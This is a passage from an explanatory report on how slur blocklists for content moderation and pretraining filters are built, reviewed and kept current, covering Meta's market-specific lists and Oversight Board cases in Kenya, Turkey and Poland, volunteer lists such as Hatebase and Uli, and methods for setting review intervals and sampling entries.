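To check for such losses, the researchers chose five control words in advance: "karen", "snowflake", "ratchet", "shill" and "thuggish". All five reached the final list. However, the instructions for the early-twentieth-century role gave "snowflake" as an example of a word that wasn't offensive, so the model had half the answer for that word. The researchers also picked clear examples as controls, and the method may still lose subtler ones.

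Every word on the final list became more offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources. The old texts are newspapers, which rarely printed slurs, while most of the modern posts come from extremist forums. A word that was once a common insult and is now harmless would be hard to find in such material.

HALTT also can't discover a slur that is missing from all nine original lists. Its 19 words are more useful for testing filters than for blocking text. One of them is "curry", an insult for South Asians, and blocking it would cause the same false alarms as blocking "gammon".

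### Why people need to review the results

All these methods use context to estimate a word's meaning, and context is often misleading, as it was for "immigrants" in the invented example. Someone has to read examples of each proposed word in use before adding it to the blocklist.

Mistakes multiply if the program uses its own suggestions as new seeds. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* reported that 64% of the words proposed from a real slur were right. At that rate, if nobody checks the suggestions and wrong words lead only to more wrong words, 41% of the second round would be right and 26% of the third. Sasse and colleagues let word2vec expand its list for up to ten rounds, and it always scored best after the first or second round.

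Gao and colleagues ran into the same problem when they built a system that learned slurs from tweets. Starting with 20 seed words, it labelled every tweet that contained one as hateful, then looked for other words that were at least 100 times as frequent in those tweets as in tweets generally. It added these words to the list and repeated the process. On its own, this system had a precision of only 32%.

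When the researchers paired the system with a classifier that could also supply new hateful tweets, the precision of the learned word list rose to 57%. The classifier gave the system a second source of evidence, so it depended less on its own earlier predictions. Even then, of 261 learned terms that weren't in existing slur databases, the researchers considered only 86 to be strong slurs. Most of the others came from discussions of identity and politics, and the published examples include "heretics" and "unamerican".

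Rare words are a problem because the software has few examples to learn from. Gao and colleagues considered a word only if it occurred at least ten times in the tweets already labelled hateful. With a lower minimum, the software would find new slurs sooner but also pick up more words that appear in hateful tweets by chance. A moderator who understands one explicit post, or a user who reports it and explains the word, can identify a slur long before there is enough text for a reliable embedding.

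Most of these methods also only add words. Ali and colleagues leave the removal of old ones to future work. In principle, a maintainer could find words to remove by recalculating the embeddings every year and checking whether a listed word is becoming less similar to the other slurs. But a reclaimed slur can be friendly in most posts and vicious in the rest, and an ordinary embedding would average the two uses, so a person would still have to read the posts before deleting the word.

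## How maintained slur lists are reviewed

People decide which words to add to a list or remove, though software can suggest words. Meta is a useful example because it has described its procedure and the Oversight Board has examined several of the results. Other lists depend on volunteers, activists or small organisations and go wrong in different ways.

### Meta's procedure

Meta keeps a separate slur list for each "market", its term for a region or community, because people in two countries can share a language without sharing its insults. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) describes how a word gets onto a list:

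1. A regional team studies what the word means locally, how people use it and how common it is on Meta's platforms.
2. The team collects and assesses at least 50 pieces of content that contain the word.
3. Policy staff review the evidence and check it against Meta's rules.

People may still use a word on Meta's slur list about themselves, in a harmless second meaning or in an explicitly positive way, and they may discuss it, report on it or condemn it. If a moderator can't tell from the context whether an exception applies, the post counts as a violation under Meta's rules. Meta removed the posts with reclaimed slurs that the Board considered in June 2026, even though its rules permitted them.

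Separate lists let Meta treat the same word differently in different places. In 2021, an Instagram account posted pictures of Arabic insults for effeminate men in order to reclaim them. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta removed one of the words from its general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. If Meta judged the word correctly, a single Arabic list would have treated it wrongly for one of the two audiences, as a single English list does with "spaz".

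Fifty posts are enough to recognise a word that is nearly always hostile, but they give only a rough estimate of an entry's precision. If 40 of 50 randomly chosen posts are hostile, the true share could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Meta's page doesn't require a random sample, and a team that started from users' complaints would find mostly hostile posts. The 50-post minimum can also delay listing a new slur in a small language, where that many posts may take a while to appear.

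Meta promises to audit its slur list every year to decide which words to remove. Operations staff and regional teams judge whether each word is still offensive enough to stay. Regional teams can propose changes at other times, and Meta asks civil society groups for suggestions.

Meta has been less consistent about the timing. In 2023, it told the Oversight Board that audits took place each January. In a June 2025 update to *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), it wrote that they were annual, with extra ones around elections and during crises. But according to the Board's December 2025 decision, *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the frequency "depends on Meta's allocation of its resources including regional expertise". The 2025 audit started in July. If staffing determines the schedule, audits are presumably most likely to be delayed in markets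 where Meta has few experts, which are also where its staff are least likely to notice a mistake without an audit.

Meta's public description is out of date. In August 2026, the page still carried the date August 2022. It defines a slur as an "inherently offensive" word, a definition Meta dropped in May 2023. The new definition covers words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", often because of their link to historical discrimination and violence. In 2023, Meta also tested a new kind of audit. Staff first study a word's history and use. If the word meets the definition, they then count how many sampled posts fall under the exceptions. Meta told the Board that its earlier process had relied on subjective criteria, applied them inconsistently and left too few records.

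Most of what outsiders know about how the lists work in practice comes from Oversight Board cases. The Board chose these cases because something appeared to have gone wrong, so they can show how errors arise but not how common they are. Estimating an error rate would require checking a random sample of entries and looking for slurs that the lists lack. The Board came closest to doing this in 2023, when Meta gave it full access to the lists. Some lists ran to several pages and others were much shorter. The Board found many entries, across markets, that might be ordinary insults or not hateful at all, but it didn't publish a count. Some members also thought that many obvious slurs were missing.

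### "Tugeges" in Kenya

"Tugeges" comes from a Kikuyu verb meaning to stare in puzzlement. During Kenya's August 2022 general election, people widely used it for Kikuyu voters who they thought hadn't considered the consequences of their vote. The Kikuyu are the country's largest ethnic group, and ethnic hatred had contributed to the post-election violence of 2008, in which 1,200 people died.

Meta added the word to its list for Swahili markets in January 2024, about 17 months after the election. It translated the word as "retarded Kikuyu". The Legal Journal on Technology's *Public Comment* (2025), a submission to the Board, calls this translation an extreme misinterpretation that could itself incite violence.

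By early 2025, many Kenyans were using "tugeges" for anyone who followed a politician blindly, whatever their ethnicity. That February, a Facebook user wrote that a politician's statement was meant for "tugeges", meaning the politician's supporters. Meta's software removed the comment, and a moderator rejected the user's appeal. The Oversight Board asked Meta about the word in June. In July, Meta took it off its slur list, 18 months after adding it, and restored the comment on 23 July.

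The Board thinks the word could have qualified as a slur around the 2022 election but no longer did by February 2025, and arguably not even in January 2024. On that view, Meta added the word to the list after the period when listing it might have been useful, and the listing mainly did harm. If Meta had kept to an annual schedule, at least one audit would have fallen within those 18 months, so either the audit didn't take place or it left the word on the list.

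Not all local opinion moved in the direction the Board describes. Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a government body that monitors hate speech, said in September 2023 that it had no plans to ban the word. In June 2024, it warned people not to use the word for political opponents because it "demeans and dehumanizes people", though it didn't add the word to its own lexicon of hate speech. A regional team that followed the Commission's statements could reasonably have become more worried about the word after listing it.

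Automatic removal made outdated entries more harmful. In January 2025, Meta announced it would rely less on software to find hateful posts and more on users' reports. It made an exception for Kenya, where campaigning for the 2027 election had already begun, and let software find and remove listed slurs. This policy makes sense in a country with a history of election violence, but it also means that when an entry is outdated, the software removes political speech during a campaign.

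### "İngiliz uşağı" in Turkey

The Turkish phrase "İngiliz uşağı" means "servant of the British" and accuses someone of working for British or Western interests. It dates back to the Ottoman Empire, where critics used it for leaders they thought were too close to Britain. The accusation is serious, but it doesn't attack anyone's ethnicity or religion.

On 8 February 2023, two days after earthquakes that killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, a former member of parliament for the ruling party shouted the phrase at Istanbul's opposition mayor. Three Turkish news organisations posted video of the confrontation, which Meta removed because the phrase was on its slur list. By then, the posts together had more than 1.1 million views, according to the Oversight Board's *Political dispute ahead of Turkish elections* (2023). Meta also blocked one account from posting for 24 hours and another from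 broadcasting live for three days, while the country was recovering from the earthquakes and preparing for elections in May.

Meta restored the posts on 28 March, after the Board had chosen the case, and removed the phrase from the list on 12 April. An audit of the Turkish list, begun in January as part of Meta's election preparations, independently concluded that the phrase should be removed. Meta also removed other phrases that combined "servant" with a nationality as a result of the audit. The audit worked, but it finished about two months after the confrontation.

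This entry was wrong from the start rather than out of date, because the phrase had always been a political accusation. Meta couldn't tell the Board when or why it had added the phrase, only that the phrase had been on the list since at least 2021. Without a record of the original reasons, an auditor can't check whether they still apply and has to investigate the term from scratch.

Repeated review of the posts didn't catch the error because the moderators were applying the list correctly. In eight initial reviews, they judged the posts to be violations six times, and further reviewers confirmed the removals. The Board pointed out that Meta's safeguards test whether moderators follow the rules but seem to give them no way to report that a rule is wrong. A moderator who speaks Turkish could have spotted this error quickly, so a button for questioning an entry might have helped more than another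 round of review.

### "Murzyn" in Poland

The dispute over "Murzyn", a Polish word for a Black person, was about whether to add it to a slur list. The word had once meant "slave", but many Poles in the twentieth century considered it neutral, and some still do. The Polish news site wMeritum quotes an opinion that the linguist Marek Łaziński wrote for the website of the Polish Language Council, the country's official advisory body on language. Łaziński says the word was once the basic, neutral term but now has negative associations and has become rare in the press. In 2020, the Council advised that the word was archaic and pejorative and people should not use it in public life.

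Meta considered the word in 2023 and decided not to list it. Meta said the word had historically been neutral, though people could use it contemptuously, and that listing it could lead to wrongful removals because it resembled other words. The second reason concerns the filter's accuracy rather than whether the word is offensive.

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the far-right alliance Confederation used the word in an anti-immigration meme that drew about 170,000 views. Ten users reported it, and Meta left it up. In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (April 2025), a majority of the Oversight Board called the word a slur and advised Meta to add it to its Polish slur list. The majority gave particular weight to the views of Black people in Poland, who consider the word derogatory and harmful. A minority argued that offensiveness isn't enough and that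 Meta's definition requires clearer evidence that the word itself creates exclusion and intimidation.

The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objected that the Board was adding the word ad hoc, when Meta's regional teams hadn't found that people consistently used it as a slur. Case-by-case additions could make a list arbitrary, since the Board sees only the few words that appear in its cases. But Meta's process had either not consulted the people the word describes or given their view little weight. The Board recommended that Meta consult such groups in future audits.

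Meta then reassessed the word and now treats "murzyn" as a "proxy term", a word that stands for a protected group, according to the appendix to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Meta, March 2026). A post that attacks people it calls "murzyn" breaks the rules, but the word alone doesn't. Meta says it has implemented the recommendation in part and considers the matter closed, so it evidently didn't add the word to the slur list.

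Treating the word as a proxy term avoids removing old books, quotations and the speech of people who still think the word is neutral. However, this approach probably wouldn't catch another meme like Confederation's, because the Board's majority thought Meta's rules would have allowed the post without the slur. Five years passed between the Language Council's advice and this decision. A faster review could have reached the same compromise in 2023, since the arguments on both sides had hardly changed.

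### Lists outside the large platforms

Two other projects and several volunteer lists divide the work of review differently. Hatebase was a Canadian project that supplied the search terms Davidson and colleagues used to collect their tweets. Uli, a browser extension from the Indian civic technology group Tattle, hides slurs on its users' screens. The table compares both projects with Meta's lists and the public lists already described.

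| List | Who decides | Who can object | If money or interest runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's lists | Regional and policy staff | Users can appeal a removal; the Board and invited groups can question an entry | Audits may become less frequent |
| Hatebase (2013–2022) | Users proposed words and editors settled disputes | Users could edit each other's definitions | The data service closed, but the website stayed up as an archive |
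| Uli | Tattle and its contributors, and each user for their own screen | Users and contributors | Others can copy the code, but someone has to keep it working |
| Shutterstock's list and *LDNOOBW V2* | Whoever runs the project | Anyone can suggest a change or start a separate version | Old copies stay in use without updates |

Hatebase started in 2013 in partnership with the Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that helps communities at risk of mass atrocities. The idea was that a rise in hateful language might give early warning of violence. Users added words and "sightings", which were reports of when and where someone had used a word. By December 2013, the database had 60,000 entries with dates, according to Global Voices' *Say What?! Website Collects Hate Speech for Genocide Prevention* (2013).

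Dated sightings help maintainers keep a list current because they show when people start or stop reporting a word. But users reported only hateful uses, so the sightings couldn't show whether harmless uses had become more common. Users could have kept reporting a reclaimed slur long after most people had started using it in a friendly way.

Hatebase also had written rules for admitting words. Under Hatebase's *What qualifies as hate speech?*, a word had to refer to a specific group and be in common use, and an anonymous definition on the slang website Urban Dictionary wasn't enough. The rules covered whether a word had a hateful sense but not how often people used it in that sense, which may explain why "bird" and "charlie" were included.

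When two users kept undoing each other's changes, Hatebase's editors could temporarily lock the entry while they looked elsewhere for a neutral definition, as *What does it mean when a piece of vocabulary is "frozen"?* explains. Editors usually disabled a word that didn't seem hateful if nobody could supply convincing citations, and users couldn't add it again, according to Hatebase's page on disabled words. This saved editors from repeating old arguments, but it would also have stopped users from re-adding a harmless word that later became a slur, unless an editor stepped in.

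Hatebase supplied data to technology companies, including TikTok, and let them decide whether to delete messages, block users or alert a moderator. In Milénio Stadium's *Who determines what's hate?*, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association expresses concern about how companies used the data. Someone whose post was removed because of a Hatebase entry might never have learned that Hatebase was involved, and so would have had little chance of getting the entry corrected.

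A very small team maintained Hatebase. Anyone could contribute without being an expert, but in an interview with the Internet Health Report (2022), the team called getting more contributions from different regions and languages a huge challenge. The organisation closed the service that same year. It explains on its website that it wanted to focus on other initiatives, and doesn't mention funding. It deleted its users' data and shut down the API that other programs had used to get the words.

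When Hatebase closed, a company with a live connection stopped receiving updates and had to notice that they had stopped, while a researcher's saved copy kept working but grew older. For example, Stranisci and Hardmeier's test of web pages from 2024 used the shortened version of Hatebase that Davidson and colleagues had published seven years earlier.

Uli avoids some of these problems because it hides words only for people who choose to install the extension. If an entry is wrong, everyone else still sees the original post. Tattle built Uli with the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, to help people who face gender-based abuse online. Activists and researchers contributed slurs in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, and users can add their own. Contributors who have received such abuse may recognise a new insult before a platform's staff do. But they know best the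 abuse aimed at people like themselves, so a list like this can miss slurs aimed at groups that took no part.

Lack of upkeep does less permanent damage when a list is on a public code-sharing site, because other people can build on it. *LDNOOBW V2* started from existing lists, which its compiler could use without asking permission because their owners had published them. But nobody has to tell users of an old list that a longer successor exists, so they may miss the added entries.

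### Should slur lists be public?

Meta doesn't publish its lists, and the Oversight Board has argued with the company about this since 2021. That May, a regional news outlet in Colombia shared a video of protesters chanting at the country's president. The chant included a Spanish slur for gay men that Colombians also commonly use to mean "dude" or "idiot". Meta removed the video. In *Colombia protests*, the Oversight Board overturned the removal because the video was in the public interest, but accepted that Meta had good reason to list the word.

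The Board argued for openness because people can follow a rule only if they know what it forbids. Colombians who use the word for their friends might not realise that Meta had banned it. The Board asked for examples from the list, including borderline words, but didn't ask Meta to publish the whole list.

In *Colombian Protest Video* (2021), Meta said that merely mentioning slurs can demean people and create "an environment of intimidation and exclusion", and that it didn't want people to come across them when reading its rules. It promised to consider publishing examples and to explain how it handles borderline words. In 2022, the Oversight Board asked Meta to explain how it creates, enforces and audits the lists. Meta published a description of its procedure that August, but outsiders still can't check the entries.

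The Turkish case shows the harm this secrecy can do. Meta told the three news organisations that their posts broke its hate speech rules, but not that the reason was a slur, or which one. All three appealed, and moderators upheld the removals. An editor who had known that "servant of the British" was the problem could have explained that it wasn't an ethnic insult. Meta said its notices were vague because its systems identify the general policy more reliably than the specific rule. That is a fair concern for a classifier, but when a listed word triggers the removal, the system has already identified the word.

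Another common argument for secrecy is that a public list helps people avoid the filter, though Meta's 2021 reply doesn't mention it. People who want to post abuse can often find out what a filter catches by trying different words, and a hidden list may not stay secret for long. GitHub stored Copilot's list in coded form, and a university researcher still worked out most of the words. Hiding long-established slurs achieves especially little, because many are already in Shutterstock's list, which anyone can download.

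The case for secrecy is stronger for new code words, because publishing one would explain it to people who had never heard of it and prompt its users to choose another. A platform could publish its older entries and ambiguous phrases, where public correction is most useful, and show recent code words only to trusted reviewers. It could put the public list behind a warning so that nobody comes across slurs by accident.

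Meta is trying a more limited form of openness. It has begun asking its Trusted Partners, selected organisations in high-risk countries, to suggest words to add in its next audit, and it plans to consult them about disputed entries. This should help with gaps like the one in Poland, but to catch mistakes like those in Kenya and Turkey, the partners would need to see the words already listed. Meta says it will let them review the lists early if it proposes significant changes, but an old entry that nobody at Meta has questioned might not come up for review.

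Platforms can also warn people before punishing them. Over 12 weeks in 2023, Meta told some users that a post might break its rules, and they deleted the post more than 20% of the time, according to the Oversight Board. After the Kenyan case, the Board recommended more prompts of this kind. In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025), Meta pointed to a short course that lets first-time offenders clear the penalty from their account. More than 80% of the users who started the course finished it. But a course about the rules doesn't help someone who used "tugeges" as a political insult and broke the rules only because the list was wrong. A notice that named the word and let the user dispute its listing would give that person a remedy and Meta's auditors an early sign that the word's meaning had changed.

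## Setting a review schedule for a word list

Meta couldn't say when or why it had listed the Turkish phrase for "servant of the British", and it kept "tugeges" on a list for 18 months. Maintainers can make such mistakes less likely by recording why they added each term and deciding in advance when to check it again. Researchers have tested parts of this process on classifiers and other word lists, but nobody seems to have tested a complete review schedule on a slur list.

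### What to record for each entry

Most lists contain only words, so a reviewer can't tell which meaning the maintainer objected to. The 19 words in HALTT, the lexicon by Franzese and colleagues, have 117 senses, only 44 of them derogatory. A useful record includes the offensive sense, the language and country, when the word was added and on what evidence, the permitted uses, and what happens when the word is matched. It also includes a date on which the entry lapses unless someone renews it.

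Here is a record for "gammon" on an imaginary British politics forum. The listing date, lapse date and sample of posts are invented.

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Word | gammon |
| Listed sense | Insult for an angry, red-faced, middle-aged white man, usually a Brexit supporter |
| Other senses | Cured pork |
| Language and country | English, United Kingdom |
| Date listed | 1 December 2026 |
| Evidence | Collins Dictionary's 2018 word-of-the-year shortlist; 40 of 50 random matches on the forum were abusive |
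| Permitted uses | Food; quoting or discussing the insult; people describing themselves |
| Action on a match | Flag for a moderator |
| Lapses | 1 December 2027 |

Some research lexicons already have several of these fields. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) records each term's offensive and harmless meanings, the kind of group it targets and a link to the source. Cui and colleagues give each Chinese expression's older and current meanings, its origin, an explanation of the change and an example sentence. Neither format includes a lapse date.

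Language models can do much of the writing. Liartis and colleagues used a language model to draft descriptions from Wiktionary entries. Two legal experts then checked all 288 Greek entries and a tenth of the 3,904 English and 1,644 French ones, and found over 90% of those they checked satisfactory.

The descriptions may also make a filter more accurate. In the same project, one check looked for listed terms and had a language model read the description before judging each match. A second check had a model judge the text without the vocabulary. In tests on English, French and Greek tweets, the two checks together did better than the second check alone. But the combined system flagged a text if either check did, so some of the improvement may have come from having two checks.

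### Lapse dates

An entry with a lapse date drops off the list unless someone renews it. Automatic removal is a good default for code words and political nicknames, which may be harmless again within a year. It is dangerous for long-established slurs, because a volunteer project whose maintainer lost interest would gradually start letting them through.

When an entry lapses, it is safer to have the filter flag matches instead of blocking them and notify the maintainer. The maintainer can also set code words to lapse after a few months and established slurs after several years.

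Nobody appears to have tested lapse dates for slurs. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is the sliding window, which *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) describes as retraining a model on only the newest data and discarding the rest. Justen and colleagues suggest that outdated comments may have harmed one of their German classifiers. In their other experiment, however, news vocabulary seemed to accumulate, which is evidence against deleting words only because they are old.

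### Fixed dates, triggers or constant sampling

A maintainer can review a list at fixed intervals, after events such as elections or a rise in successful appeals, or whenever a continuous sample of messages shows a problem.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared fixed and triggered updates for classifiers in 3,933 simulated runs. In the main simulation, each classifier received 10,000 examples, and the rule for labelling them changed halfway through. Each classifier could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. One method spaced the retraining evenly, another retrained when recent errors passed a threshold, and a third retrained when a statistical test detected a change in the error rate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the change.

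| Method | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Statistical test | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| No retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Retraining at fixed intervals worked clearly better than retraining triggered by an error threshold or a statistical test, except when the rule kept switching back and forth, where the differences could have been due to chance. The error threshold often reacted to random noise and did about two thirds or more of its retraining before anything had changed. The statistical test often missed gradual change.

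These results apply only partly to a word list. When Dasari let the classifiers learn a little from every new example, the retraining schedule made no practical difference. A maintainer who adds words as soon as people report them does something similar, but only for the reported errors. An election is also a better trigger for a review than a noisy error rate, because its date is known months ahead.

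A rise in successful appeals is a poor trigger for a review on its own. Appeals concern posts that the platform removed, so they don't reveal abuse that the list missed. In the Turkish and Kenyan cases, moderators also rejected the appeals because the words were on the list. The total number of appeals disputing a listed word, successful or not, would have been a better warning.

User reports are an incomplete guide to missed abuse. On Pinterest, the share of views that went to rule-breaking content was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

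Continuous sampling doesn't depend on anyone complaining or noticing an event, but it takes the most work. It can also lead to too many reviews. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that retrain whenever they detect a change do it far too often when retraining is expensive. A small change in a sample should therefore prompt a closer look, and only a large change should prompt a full review.

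The best schedule is probably a review at fixed intervals, with extra reviews before elections and after sudden changes such as the pandemic, when Justen and colleagues' classifiers lost accuracy. The maintainer should reserve some hours for the scheduled reviews so that extra reviews prompted by false alarms don't take up all the available time. Dasari's experiment on classifiers didn't test this kind of combination, leaving it to future work, and it is also untested for slur lists.

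Each review also has to finish before the next one is due. In Dasari's simulation, when retraining took 520 steps and updates were scheduled every 500, the system skipped every other update.

### Calculating an interval

Reviewing a word list too often wastes time, but waiting too long lets errors accumulate. One could measure the harm from an outdated list by the hours moderators spend dealing with missed abuse and wrongful removals. Suppose a review takes C hours and removes all of this harm, after which the monthly harm grows by g hours every month.

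After t months, the harm is gt hours a month. Over an interval of T months, it adds up to gT²/2 hours. Adding the cost of one review and dividing by T gives the average monthly cost:

A(T) = C/T + gT/2

The cost is lowest where its rate of change with T is zero:

−C/T² + g/2 = 0, so T = √(2C/g)

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that a review takes 30 hours. For a list of code words with g = 5, the best interval is √(60/5), or about 3.5 months. For a list of established slurs with g = 0.25, it is √(60/0.25), or about 15.5 months. Reviewing the code words only once a year would take an average of 32.5 hours a month, compared with 17.3 at the best interval. It therefore makes sense to review different kinds of entries on different schedules.

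The maintainer doesn't need a precise value for g. An estimate double the true value shortens the interval by about 29% but raises the average workload by only 6%. If errors took four hours to deal with in the first month after a review and ten hours in the seventh, g would be about 1 and the interval about 7.7 months.

The formula assumes that losses grow steadily, but they often don't. In the invented decay model, the list with a stable core loses less recall each month than the month before, as its code words go out of date. The formula also can't predict a sudden jump in losses, so triggered reviews are still needed.

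Harm and staff time are also hard to express in the same unit. Regol and colleagues list the ratio between the cost of retraining and the cost of poor performance among the main difficulties in deciding when to retrain. A maintainer who counts only staff hours leaves out the harm to people who read the abuse or lose their posts, so g will be too low and the interval too long. No one seems to have measured g for a slur list or tested the formula on one.

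### Testing an entry

To test an entry, a moderator reads a random sample of its matches in context. The earlier range of 67–89% for 40 abusive posts out of 50 is a Wilson interval, a standard measure of how far such an estimate could be off by chance:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of matches that are abusive (0.8), n is the number of matches read (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 160 of 200 matches are abusive, the interval narrows to 74–85%, so reading four times as many matches roughly halves its width.

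Whether 50 posts are enough depends on the decision. A platform that deletes posts automatically only if an entry's precision is at least 90% can already rule this entry out. If the minimum is 75%, the platform needs a larger sample.

*MuTox* (2024) reports this kind of check on an existing list of toxic words, using a dataset of speech. Of the 110 English entries that matched anything, only 59 had a precision above 40%. Mild insults such as "stupid" and "fool" did worst because they matched often but were rarely toxic. Slurs tended to be precise but accounted for little of the toxic speech.

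Reading 50 matches for each of Shutterstock's 403 English entries, or 20,150 posts in total, would take about 168 hours at 30 seconds per post. A maintainer with less time could start with mild words that match often and check the rarely matched slurs later.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for disagreement about what is abusive, which can be large. In the study by Deas and colleagues, the three speakers of African American English disagreed about stereotypes but largely agreed on whether a text had features of the dialect. Deciding whether a post is abusive is more like judging a stereotype than recognising a dialect.

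If a second moderator calls only 32 of the same 50 posts abusive, the interval for that moderator's judgements is about 50–76%. Reading more posts won't settle the difference. The moderators need to find out whether they understood the posts differently or disagree about the rule. At least one reader should belong to the group that the word targets, and the record should include any disagreement between readers.

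### Looking for missed abuse

A sample of matches can't reveal a slur that isn't on the list, so someone also has to read messages that the filter didn't flag.

Finding the abusive messages that a filter misses takes much longer than finding the ones it flags, because most unflagged messages are harmless. In the earlier example, the filter flags 120 of 1,000 messages, including 80 of the 100 abusive ones. A moderator would find 20 abusive messages by reading about 30 flagged ones, but would have to read all 880 unflagged messages to find the 20 that the filter missed.

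Violations are even harder to find on a large platform. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook estimated the violations left after automatic removal. For some policies, only one item in 10,000 to 100,000 broke the rules. Reviewers labelled about 1,000 items a day for each policy, and on many days they found no violations. The researchers therefore pooled up to 30 days of labels, which makes estimates steadier but can hide a sudden rise in violations.

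Some partial checks take less work than a full review. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) describes a search for toxic words that a list missed because it lacked a plural or a verb form. Such a search finds missing forms of words already on the list, but not unrelated new words.

Pinterest's system reduces the reading by sampling posts with more views and higher risk scores more often, then correcting for this by counting a post that was ten times as likely to be drawn a tenth as much. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. This method would probably help less with new slurs, because a scoring model that doesn't recognise a word is likely to give the post a low score.

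Dobi and colleagues also replaced most human labelling with a language model, which cut the cost by more than 90%. The system labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in typical policy areas and can detect weekly changes of about 5–7% in the violation rate. But even a tiny error rate matters when violations are rare. If one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the model wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of the items it flags will be harmless. When the estimate jumps, the system relabels the sample, and experts check the items that most influence the result.

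The system measures violations of whole policies, mostly in images and video, so it isn't a test of slur lists. A small forum could use the same approach on a few hundred messages a month. People would check every message the model flags, and they would also need to check some of those it passes, because the model may not know the newest slurs.

### Live filters and pretraining filters

A live filter checks messages as people send them, and its maintainer can correct a bad entry within a day. The correction stops the error from affecting new messages, though people may already have lost posts or read abuse.

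A pretraining filter has longer-lasting effects. If a developer takes "queer" off the list after training a model, the model still hasn't learned from the pages that the entry excluded. The developer can add some of those pages in later training, but the rest stay missing until it trains a new model from scratch.

For pretraining, the harm depends on how good the list is on the day the developer uses it, so the interval formula doesn't apply, and the date of the next filtering run matters more than the number of months since the last review. It is worth reading more matches per entry than for a live filter. Those matches should come from the new crawl, since an entry that is precise on a forum may mostly match recipes on the web.

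### Tagging documents instead of deleting them

Developers can make filtering mistakes easier to correct by tagging documents instead of deleting them. The second version of *RedPajama* keeps the raw text of 84 web crawls from 2014 to 2023. In a subset of about 50 trillion tokens, each document comes with 46 measurements, including the count of blocklist matches described earlier. Users can apply C4's rules to these measurements to create a corpus similar to C4.

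*Suri* (2024), a project on writing long texts, used the same tag as eBay's *LiLiuM* but accepted no matches. Either team could go back to the documents it had left out if it changed its mind, but a developer who has only the finished C4 can't.

The tag would be more useful if it included the matched words and the list version. A count alone doesn't show whether a page matched an unmistakable slur or a word that has since become harmless. If the tag recorded the words, a developer who removed a word from the list could find the affected pages without rescanning the whole corpus.

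Tagging requires far more storage. The second version of *RedPajama* takes up 270 terabytes, compared with 0.3 for C4, though much of the difference comes from including more crawls and languages. *RedPajama* reports large differences in performance between small models trained on differently filtered versions, which is a good reason to keep the choice of filters open. Those experiments varied several filters at once, so they don't show how much tagging helps with slurs. Tagging also doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

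### Keeping dated versions

A maintainer should save a dated copy of the list at every change, note the reason, and log which version produced each removal. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a rise in removals came from more abuse or from a new entry. Users of Perspective had this problem when Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it.

Before switching to a new version, the maintainer can run both versions on the same recent messages and read a sample of the messages that only one version flags. This takes little time because most messages get the same result from both. Pinterest makes a similar comparison when it updates the model that scores posts for sampling. It also stores the version of the policy, prompt and labelling model with each day's results, and sometimes relabels old samples after a change to keep the figures comparable.

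These practices are well established for software and data, though no study seems to have measured how much they improve a slur list. They take almost no effort for a file of a few hundred words. An old copy would also let researchers test directly how fast a list goes out of date, which has not yet been done.
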